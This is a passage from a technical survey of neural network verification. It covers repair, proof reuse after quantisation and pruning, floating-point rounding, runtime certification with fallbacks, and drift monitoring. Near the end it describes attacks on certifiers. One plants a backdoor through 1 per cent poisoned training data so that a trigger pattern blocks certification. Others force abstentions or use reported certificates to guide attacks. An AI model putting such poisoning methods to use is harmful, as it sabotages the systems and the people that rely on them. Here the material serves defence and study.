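A repair took 18 seconds on average. Only the zero is guaranteed. After the repair, programs that search for unfair decisions still found, on average, 5 to 16 per cent as many as before.

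The results on the German Credit dataset should be treated with caution. Both repaired networks were 69.67 per cent accurate, and none of the tests found any unfairness in them. However, about 70 per cent of the people in the dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would produce much the same figures. After any such repair, a team should check that the network still gives both answers rather than the same one for everyone.

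ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, repairs only controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. A controller's mistake may lead to harm only several steps later. For example, a car that is already too close and too fast will crash even if it brakes, so the repair has to change an earlier action. When verification fails, ReachECO looks for a safe alternative at that step and, if none exists, moves back one step at a time. On five cruise controllers, it took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in 12.6 per cent of the cells. All five then provably never collided from the specified starting states. Fine-tuning for the same purpose produced no controller that was safe in every simulation. The systems tested had few inputs.

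### What a proof can reveal

A successful proof can still expose a weakness. ProFIt, which *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduced, looks for the features on which a robustness proof relies. It starts from the range that the verifier computed for each unit in the last hidden layer:

1. Rank the units by how much they could affect the margin. A unit with a range of 0.2 to 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 in the margin scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
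2. Disconnect the lower-ranked half from the output and run the verifier again.
3. If the proof still succeeds, discard those units and halve the remainder. If it fails, keep the upper half and look for units to discard in the lower half.
4. For each unit that remains, compute how strongly each pixel influences it, averaged over the permitted inputs, and display the result as an image.

With 1,000 units, this takes about ten verifier runs. Singh and colleagues compare the resulting images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Proofs for ordinarily trained networks relied on pixels with no meaningful connection to the object. Adversarial training removed some of the spurious features. Certified training with CROWN-IBP removed all of them but also lost some meaningful ones. COLT, which combines attacks with certified training, kept the meaningful features and filtered out spurious ones.

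Knowing which parts of an image the proofs depend on could guide retraining. If the proofs for stop signs depend on the sky behind them, the team can collect photos of stop signs against other backgrounds, or switch to a training method that combines attacks with bounds. It can then compare images of what the proofs depend on before and after retraining.

The evidence for doing so is weak. People judged by eye which features were meaningful, and the comparison does not test whether retraining in response to the images produces a better network. The images may also look cleaner partly because robust training tends to smooth a network's gradients. ProFIt needs a successful proof, so it cannot explain why a particular input failed. For now, it is best used to suggest which data to collect, and clean and certified accuracy on validation images can then show whether the retraining worked.

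## Keeping certificates valid when the model changes

A proof covers one exact set of weights, because the verifier computes every bound from them. Every repair therefore produces a new network that has no certificate.

Even a tiny change to the weights can make a certified property false. The margin used to explain the verification methods, m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.2, has its minimum of 0.2 at x = 0. If the team stores the weights 2 and −1 in 8 bits, each must be a whole number of steps of 2/127. The weight −1 is −63.5 steps, which rounds to −64, or about −1.008. The minimum margin drops to 0.192, so the property still holds. If the constant were 1.005 instead of 1.2, the same rounding would lower the minimum from 0.005 to −0.003 and create a counterexample.

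This kind of rounding, called quantisation, makes a network smaller and faster, as does pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero or removes whole units. Fine-tuning and repair change the weights on purpose. Compilation, which turns the network file into a program for a particular device, can change the outputs even if every weight stays the same, because the compiler may reorder additions or choose a faster algorithm that rounds differently. New hardware can have the same effect.

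Running the release checks on the compressed file covers compression before the first release, but teams also update models later, and rerunning every check is slow. Singh (2022), in *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, estimates that a network in a safety-critical setting has roughly 10,000 to 100,000 specifications. At ten seconds each, checking 100,000 specifications would take about eleven and a half days on one machine. Incremental verification tries to shorten that time by reusing work from the old proof.

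### Starting from the old case splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that builds on branch and bound and stores the tree of case splits from the first proof. For the margin above, that tree has one split, at x = 0. The verifier can reuse the tree on the quantised network by starting with the two halves, which takes two bounding calls instead of three.

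The paper's own example is a network with two inputs and four ReLU units. The first proof took nine bounding calls. Four of them failed and led to splits, and the other five succeeded. Verifying the updated network from scratch also takes nine. IVAN reduces this as follows:

1. It starts from the five final cases of the old tree, so it needs only five calls.
2. It removes splits that achieved little. In the example, the first split barely raised the lower bound. IVAN deletes it together with one of the two branches below it, which leaves three final cases and three calls.
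3. If a case is still undecided on the new network, the verifier splits it further and favours the units whose splits worked best in the old proof. The example doesn't need this step.

IVAN scores a split by the smaller of its two improvements to the lower bound. A split that raises the bound from −7 to −2 in one case but only to −6.9 in the other scores 0.1, because the second case is almost as hard as the original problem.

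A badly chosen tree can slow verification but cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier recomputes every bound from the new weights and the tree's final cases always cover the whole input set.

Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old cases are sure to suffice after a small enough change to the last layer. The limit on the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the weight changes, is

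δ = b/η,

where b is the smallest lower bound in the old proof and η is the largest ℓ2 size of the values entering the last layer. In the example, b is 0.2 and the two hidden values reach at most 1 and 2, so η = √5 and δ = 0.089. The 8-bit rounding changed one weight by 0.008, well within this limit.

In the 2023 experiments, the mean speed-up was 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. The best single case ran 43 times as fast, with 14 bounding calls instead of 345. The next table compares total times for the image classifiers, first for quantised networks and then for networks with random changes to every weight. A figure below 1 means that IVAN was slower than starting from scratch.

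| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The gains shrink as the weights move further from their original values. IVAN also ran slightly slower on easy properties, but these take so little time that the slowdown hardly matters.

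These networks had fewer than 10,000 units, and the verifiers were slower than today's. Leading tools now settle each ACAS Xu competition problem within two minutes, so there is less time to save. The 2023 figures don't show how much the method would add to a current verifier.

Another approach is to bound how much the new network's output can differ from the old one's. Ugare and colleagues mention ReluDiff, a 2020 tool that does this. If the weight −1 in the example becomes −1.05, the margin falls by 0.05·ReLU(x + 1), which is at most 0.1. The old proof guaranteed a margin of at least 0.2, so the new margin is at least 0.1, and the new network is certified without any new splits.

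### Reusing a result from a middle layer

Some specifications come in large groups. For example, a 2 by 2 pixel patch fits into 729 positions on an MNIST digit, and robustness to such patches needs a proof for each position. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduced FANC, which shares work across such a group by storing templates. A template is a box of values at a middle layer for which the verifier has proved that the remaining layers give the right class.

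In their illustration, one input ranges from 0 to 0.1 and the other from 0.3 to 0.4. A hidden unit computes 5x₁ + 5x₂, which lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose the template for this unit covers 1 to 3. If an update changes the first weight from 5 to 6, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.6, still inside the template. If the other units also stay inside, the verifier can stop at this layer, provided it has checked the template once on the remaining layers of the new network. The verifier can reuse that check for all 729 patches.

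The median speed-up was 1.55 times for quantised networks and 1.48 times for pruned ones, with a maximum of 4.1 times. The quantisation figures exclude the time taken to build the templates. The total speed-up for verifying an original network and one quantised version ranged from 0.99 to 2.35 times, and it improves as more versions share the same templates.

FANC helps with patches, rotation, brightness and changes to a few pixels. It brought no overall gain for ordinary ℓ∞ robustness, because each image has too few specifications for a template to save more work than it takes to create. The quantised networks in these experiments converted their weights back to floating-point numbers before computing, so the proofs don't cover chips that calculate in integers, which also round the intermediate values.

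### Reusing conflicts in compressed networks

IVAN needs the old and new networks to have the same units, which rules out pruning that removes units and the repairs that add a patch network. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) stores conflicts instead of a tree. Conflicts are contradictory combinations of active and inactive units, like those that NeuralSAT records within a single proof.

Suppose the old proof ruled out the case in which units 1, 2 and 3 are all inactive. If units 1 and 2 being inactive is enough to rule it out, MUC-G4 drops unit 3 from the conflict. The shorter conflict rules out both the case where unit 3 is active and the case where it is inactive. MUC-G4 then checks whether each conflict still holds for the compressed network. If it does, the search skips every case that contains it.

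The average speed-up was 14.1 times on quantised ACAS Xu networks and 9.2 times on MNIST networks from which Li and Li had pruned 20 per cent of the connections. These speed-ups are much larger than IVAN's, but the baseline was a deliberately simple solver, and the MNIST networks had at most about 200 hidden units.

The share of each old proof that survived is more informative. On ACAS Xu, at least 90 per cent of the conflicts in every proof remained valid after quantisation. Pruning invalidated more conflicts. About 47 per cent of the MNIST proofs kept at least four-fifths of their conflicts, while 17 per cent kept less than one-fifth. In three cases, reusing the old proof slowed the search so much that starting from scratch would have been much faster.

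Conflicts can also speed up new queries about an unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses them when the input set shrinks, since a combination of active units that is impossible for one set is also impossible for any subset. This made related queries, such as those in a search for the largest provable radius, up to 1.9 times as fast.

### When reuse stops paying

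For templates, a simple formula gives the break-even point. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, assume that every layer takes equally long to verify. With L layers, templates at layer k, a share ρ of queries that fall inside a template, and an overhead c for building and checking templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time, the speed-up is

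1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L).

For example, suppose a network has seven layers, with templates at the second layer and an overhead of 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of the queries match a template, verification is about 2.1 times as fast as without templates. If only 5 per cent match, it is slightly slower. Templates save time when more than about 7 per cent of the queries match.

Even on unchanged networks, templates with fixed settings from earlier work made verification up to 1.91 times as fast where many queries matched a template and up to 14 per cent slower where few did. Networks from certified training generally had more matches than others. The researchers' tool, FastCert, tries 200 queries first, then chooses which layers to use templates at or switches templates off. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as verification with the fixed settings.

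FANC's speed advantage can vanish suddenly as more of a network's weights are pruned. On one MNIST network, FANC was 2.8 times as fast as a full run with 60 per cent of the weights pruned, 1.09 times as fast at 70 per cent and slower at 80 per cent. On another, the gain lasted until 80 per cent. Ugare and colleagues propose a quick measure of how far two networks' internal values differ, which helps to predict the gain. But the value at which the gain disappears varies between networks. At 0.16, one network had lost almost all of it and the other had lost none.

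A team should therefore time a hundred specifications with and without reuse before choosing. It should first rerun the old counterexamples on the new network, since each takes only one forward pass and any that still works shows that the new network violates that specification. Reuse is unlikely to help after retraining from new random weights, because the units no longer have the same functions.

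### The real-valued model and the program that runs

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives a number that it cannot store, which rounds back to 2⁵³. As a result,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The result of a calculation also depends on its precision. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, added from left to right, is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. A unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

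Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier can be unsound for the deployed program even if it is sound for the real-valued model. If a verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, its range always contains the exact result. But if it computes the sum above in the second order, no rounding occurs and both bounds are 1. A program that uses the first order returns 0, which is outside that range. More digits in the verifier would not help, because the exact answer is also 1.

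They prove that interval bounds do cover the program if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it, and the researchers suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. This gap explains why every verifier failed their test, described earlier.

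### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

When a program adds n products in any order, a standard estimate puts the rounding error at no more than about n·u·S, where S is the sum of the products' absolute values and u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. With 1,000 products and S = 10, the error is at most about 0.0006. For 16-bit numbers, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit is about 5. A proved margin of 0.2 is therefore far larger than the 32-bit limit but far smaller than the 16-bit limit, although typical errors are well below these limits and later layers can enlarge or shrink them.

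Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions but assumes that the network also computes exactly. On three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at radii of up to about 0.009. A search over ordinary images found none at the usual radii for these models, from 0.141 to 0.3.

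For ordinary 32-bit networks, rounding is probably a much smaller risk than a badly chosen specification or a bug in the verifier. The risk from rounding grows when precision is lower, when margins are close to zero, and when the network comes from someone the team has no reason to trust.

### Certificates that include rounding

Murray's remedy adds a term to the Lipschitz check. The usual check requires the margin to exceed K·ε, where K here limits how fast the margin itself can change. The new one requires

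margin > K·ε + D,

where D limits how far rounding can move the margin, both at the input and anywhere within the radius. If K·ε is 0.5 and D is 0.001, a margin of 0.503 passes. With D = 0.01 it fails. A larger K could not replace D, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method also checks that no value grows too large for the number format.

The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 cases. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified. The check handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Re-certifying a network with a known Lipschitz constant after an update also takes little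 computation, since the team only has to recompute the constant and repeat the check.

The other remedies change how the deployed network computes. Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole number of small steps, so 0.125 might become 125 thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order as long as none grows too large, and the rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising way to get proofs that hold for the deployed program.

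Deterministic inference still uses floating-point numbers but fixes the order of every operation, so the verifier can follow the same order. This may slow the network down, because graphics cards get much of their speed from adding numbers in whatever order is convenient. The certificate also holds only for one combination of hardware, library and batch size. For a small network on a dedicated controller, such as ACAS Xu, these drawbacks seem acceptable.

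### Verifying the program code

A team could also skip the real-valued model and verify the program directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this would be useful. SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A monotonicity property like those of the Collins network could therefore hold for the model but fail for the program.

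Researchers tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, but for now a team can use them only on small pieces of code, such as a single activation function.

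### What to rerun after a change

The table assumes that the team has new certification images, or enough of the old ones for reuse.

| Change | What remains valid | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or repair, same architecture | the specifications; the old case splits as a starting point | accuracy, attacks and every proof, incrementally if a trial shows a gain |
| Repair that adds units, or retraining from new random weights | the specifications | everything, from scratch |
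| Pruning or quantisation | the specifications; usually many of the old splits or conflicts if the change is mild | accuracy, attacks and every proof, on the compressed file |
| New compiler, library or batch size, same weights | proofs about the real-valued model | a comparison of old and new outputs; attacks on the new program; any proof with a margin close to zero or tied to the old order of operations |
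| New hardware, same weights and number format | the same | the same, on the new device |
| New hardware with a shorter number format | the specifications | everything, as after quantisation, with a fresh estimate of the rounding error |
| New base network under randomised smoothing | the specifications and the noise level | the votes for every image |
| Smaller radius, same network | every proof | only the refuted and undecided inputs |
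| Larger radius, same network | every counterexample | every proof |
| Fault found in the verifier | counterexamples that a run of the network confirms | every proof that relied on the faulty code |

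## Certifying predictions in operation

Certificates issued before release cover test inputs, but users send new ones. A system can therefore also run a certifier, meaning any verifier or smoothing procedure, on each input as it arrives:

1. The network predicts a class.
2. The certifier checks whether the prediction stays the same for every change of up to ε to this input.
3. If the check succeeds, the system returns the prediction.
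4. If it fails or runs out of time, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback.

The fallback may be a person, a simpler model, a fixed rule or a safe action such as stopping the vehicle. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) argues that a fallback model is more predictable than robustness techniques applied to the main model. A fallback model also keeps the service running when the main model is down.

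A certified prediction can still be wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for randomised smoothing on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The method certified its predictions for 70.06 per cent of the images, but only 56.08 per cent were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong even without an attack.

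A team should publish the abstention rate next to the accuracy of the certified answers. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that leaving abstentions out of the results overstates the guarantee.

### What each check costs

The last column assumes a service that receives 100,000 inputs a day, spread evenly:

| Check | Work per input | Load on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz check | one run of the network and a comparison of scores | about 1 run per second |
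| Interval bounds | about three runs in all | about 3.5 runs per second |
| Linear relaxation | grows with the square of the depth | depends on the network |
| Smoothing with 2,000 copies | 2,000 runs | about 2,300 runs per second |
| Complete verification, 1,000-second limit | up to 1,000 seconds | up to 1,157 machines |

The Lipschitz check is fast because it uses a constant computed once, before deployment. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) took 20 minutes to compute the constant for a network that classifies pictures of clothing, and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify, regardless of the network's size. They cite median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for other methods on comparable networks.

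Mangal and colleagues conclude that smoothing, linear relaxation and constraint solving take too much computation to use in operation. This is true of a busy service or a live camera, but a clinic that classifies 100 scans a day would need to run the network only about twice per second for smoothing. For a controller with few inputs, developers can certify whole regions of the input space before deployment, so the running system only has to look up whether the current input lies in one of them.

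Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation that smoothing needs by weakening the guarantee. Their method chooses the class by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, then runs the network on one more copy and approves the prediction if its score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled inputs on which they ran the full certificate. On average, an attack within the radius can then change the prediction and still get it approved for at most 5 per cent of future inputs. The method approved 56.11 per cent of the images, using 51 runs of the network for each. Running the full certificate on the rejected images raised the total to 72.35 per cent and the average number of runs to 829.

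The 5 per cent is an average, and the rate can be higher for particular classes, which an attacker could target. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, where a limited error rate is tolerable. The method is less suitable as the only defence against a determined attacker.

Bugs in the certifier are more dangerous in operation than in a test, because an attacker can choose inputs that trigger them. Tobler and colleagues found that an earlier Lipschitz certifier approved any output in which all the scores were equal, at any radius. The margin is then zero, so the check should always fail. They showed that an attacker who knows the weights can find inputs that produce such scores. Their own certifier, whose code they checked with a program verifier, rules out this fault. It certified 95.74 per cent of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, almost exactly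 as many as the unverified program.

### Can an adversarial example be certified?

Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes the check is not an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues prove that adversarial examples can be certified. Both results are correct because the two groups make different assumptions about the attacker.

Suppose an input is a single number x. The network answers A below 0 and B from 0 upwards, while the correct label is A for everything below 2. An exact certifier checks a radius of 1:

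| Original input | Input received | Prediction | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.6 | B, wrong | no |
| −0.4 | 1.6 | B, wrong | yes |
| 1.5 | 1.5, unaltered | B, wrong | yes |
| −1.5 | −0.7 | A, correct | no |

In the first row, the attacker moves the input by 1, which changes the prediction. But the new input, 0.6, is less than 1 from the boundary, so the system abstains. If the original input was classified correctly, no attack of this size can get a wrong class certified, because the original would lie within the certified radius and get the same class. Mangal and colleagues' proof depends on this limit on the attack's size.

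In the second row, the attacker moves the input by 2. The prediction changes, and the certificate is valid because every point from 0.6 to 2.6 gets the answer B. Cullen and colleagues' theorem allows this because it places no limit on the attack. They accept that the prediction cannot change if the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius.

In the third row, the network is wrong at 1.5 without any attack, and the certificate shows only that it would give the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. Neither theorem guarantees that the original prediction is correct.

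An attack outside the certified radius can still be invisible. In the earlier smoothing example, the radius did not cover a change of even one brightness step in every pixel value. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made certified classifiers mislabel images and certify the wrong labels, using changes that were large in distance but hard to see.

### Certificates as security claims

Cullen and colleagues also object that certificates can help attackers. Suppose the system in the example reports the largest radius it can certify. At −0.4 it reports 0.4, so the attacker knows that smaller changes won't alter the predicted class. At 1.6 it reports 1.6, so the attacker knows how far the altered input can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong class.

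Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack based on this idea and tested it mainly on smoothed image classifiers. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks did, and reduced the median size of the change to the input by more than 10 per cent. They recommend keeping certificates and class probabilities confidential.

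Hiding the certified radius seems sensible but of limited use, because it mainly hinders outsiders who can only send queries. The attackers in these experiments could already compute gradients through the network, and anyone who has the network can usually run the certifier too. A system that visibly abstains also reveals whether each input passed.

Their other concern is false confidence. If a supplier advertises "guaranteed" robustness, customers may drop other protections, and Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater". They recommend that developers:

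- treat a certificate as one piece of evidence in a wider risk assessment
- state which changes it covers, and how its radius compares with the distances between real inputs
- compare certification methods by computing time, memory and how easily the work can be divided
- publish code that others can audit, as the privacy project OpenDP does.

Mangal and colleagues argue for certificates on the grounds that the alternatives guarantee nothing. Cleaning inputs with a filter, or testing each one with a quick attack, may fail against a new attack. A certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including future ones. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that partial protection is still an improvement, but think poor communication is likely to undo the benefit.

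They are right about the communication, but they go too far in arguing that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and useful information. Smoothing failed to certify 30 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack. A certificate does rule out a definite set of attacks, and a supplier can accurately say, "No change of up to ε could have altered this answer."

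### Forcing the system to abstain

The last row of the table shows that an attacker can also make the system abstain when its prediction is correct. The original input, −1.5, would have passed the check, but it fails after the attacker moves it by 0.8. Leino and colleagues (2022) demonstrated such attacks on leading certified defences in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*.

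A team can measure its exposure to forced abstentions by certifying its test images at twice the operating radius, ε. If the prediction is constant within 2ε of the original image, it is also constant within ε of any input the attacker can reach. A Lipschitz check that certifies the original at 2ε will also certify the altered input at ε. LipNeXt certified 81.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 and 68.6 per cent at 72/255. An attacker limited to 36/255 therefore cannot force an abstention on the 68.6 per cent, but might on the 13.1 per cent certified only at the smaller radius.

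An attacker who can tamper with training can do more damage. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows how to give a network a hidden weakness that appears only when the input contains a certain small pattern. The network performs normally on ordinary images, so the release tests miss the weakness. When the pattern is present, the certifier can no longer prove robustness for many inputs, and the system sends these to the fallback.

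The researchers planted the weakness in a traffic-sign classifier built with certified training by adding 1 per cent of poisoned images to its training data. At a radius of 0.005, the certifier still approved 82.2 per cent of ordinary images, but only 40.8 per cent of those with the pattern. An attacker who controlled the whole training process had a larger effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.05, the certified share was 94.1 per cent without the pattern and zero with it, while accuracy stayed above 98 per cent in both cases.

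Suppose the traffic-sign classifier handles 100,000 images a day, and a person needs ten seconds for each one it refuses:

| Situation | Abstentions a day | Working hours | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 17,800 | 49 | 7 |
| Every image has the pattern | 59,200 | 164 | 21 |
| The certifier approves nothing | 100,000 | 278 | 35 |

A team of seven would fall behind within hours of an attack. An automatic fallback can keep up, but it lowers accuracy. If certified answers are 95 per cent accurate and the fallback is 80 per cent accurate, overall accuracy falls from 92 per cent on ordinary images to 86 per cent when every image has the pattern.

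Lorenz and colleagues tested three existing defences against hidden weaknesses. Two detected nothing, because they look for a pattern that pushes predictions towards one class. The third removes units that are inactive on clean data. On a digit classifier, it raised the certified share of images with the pattern that triggers the weakness from 15.6 to 38.0 per cent, still far below the 90.8 per cent for clean images.

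Lorenz and colleagues therefore advise building a fallback that can handle the full load. If that is too expensive, the team can limit how many refused inputs it accepts from one sender, deal with urgent cases first and switch to a cheaper fallback when the queue grows. The team should also control who supplies its training data and pretrained networks.

### When the inputs change

Certified accuracy on test data estimates certified accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 65 per cent on summer photographs and 30 per cent on snowy ones. If a fifth of the images contain snow, its overall certified accuracy is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 30 = 58 per cent. The network would now fail a release threshold of 60 per cent, although its weights are the same and every old proof is still valid.

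Checking each input avoids relying on the old average, but it does not detect unfamiliar inputs. In the one-dimensional example, an input of 50 gets the answer B with a certified radius of 50, even if the training data contained nothing like it. The system therefore needs a separate monitor for drift.

The abstention rate is an easy first signal to monitor because it needs no labels. Suppose the traffic-sign service normally abstains on 17.8 per cent of inputs and raises an alarm when a batch of 1,000 has at least 220 abstentions. With 100 batches a day, chance alone causes a false alarm about every three or four weeks. If drift raises the abstention rate to 25 per cent, each batch has about a 99 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. If the rate rises only to 20 per cent, the chance is about 6 per cent per batch, and detection takes about four hours on average. An attack that forces abstentions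 triggers the same alarm, so someone has to inspect the inputs to find the cause.

Other monitors check individual inputs. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) assigns each input to the most similar cluster of known data and looks up the prediction error recorded for that cluster. If the input fails a preset trust condition, the system uses the fallback without running the main model.

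*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) includes such run-time checks in the certification process and describes two difficulties. Simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar scores, so no threshold separates them well. It can also be unclear what counts as unfamiliar. For example, if the training data include snow by day and clear roads by night, but never snow by night, the network may or may not cope with snow at night.

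Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 daily inputs are unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the familiar ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Sending all the flagged inputs to the fallback may be acceptable, but experts can review only a sample.

The sample for review should also include certified predictions that caused no alarm, because the network may be confidently wrong on them. If experts check 300 randomly chosen certified predictions and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The team has to repeat the check regularly, because the result applies only to the period the sample came from.

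### Back to the specification

When the review confirms a change, the experts decide whether the new inputs belong to the system's intended use. If they don't, the team can keep sending them to the fallback. If they do, the team returns to the development cycle that Singh and colleagues describe, starting with new specifications. For snow, these might cover partly hidden signs and low contrast as well as small pixel changes. The team should then certify the current network on a labelled random sample of the new inputs and report the result separately from the earlier result. If the network fails and needs repair or retraining, the subsequent release checks have to cover both old and new conditions.

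Until the network passes, the fallback should handle the new conditions. The monitors also need new thresholds, because the current ones come from the old data. Zargarbashi and colleagues' approval threshold is easy to renew, since this only requires running the full certificate on a few hundred recent unlabeled inputs.

A new specification can also require a new monitor. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reduces this work for systems that check rules from camera images. Its monitor estimates a set of basic quantities and uses a conformal method to bound all their errors together. A single calibration then covers every rule in a given family that the team can build from those quantities, so the team can switch between these rules without recalibrating. If the images differ from those used for calibration, however, the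 error bounds may no longer hold, and the team has to recalibrate on new data.
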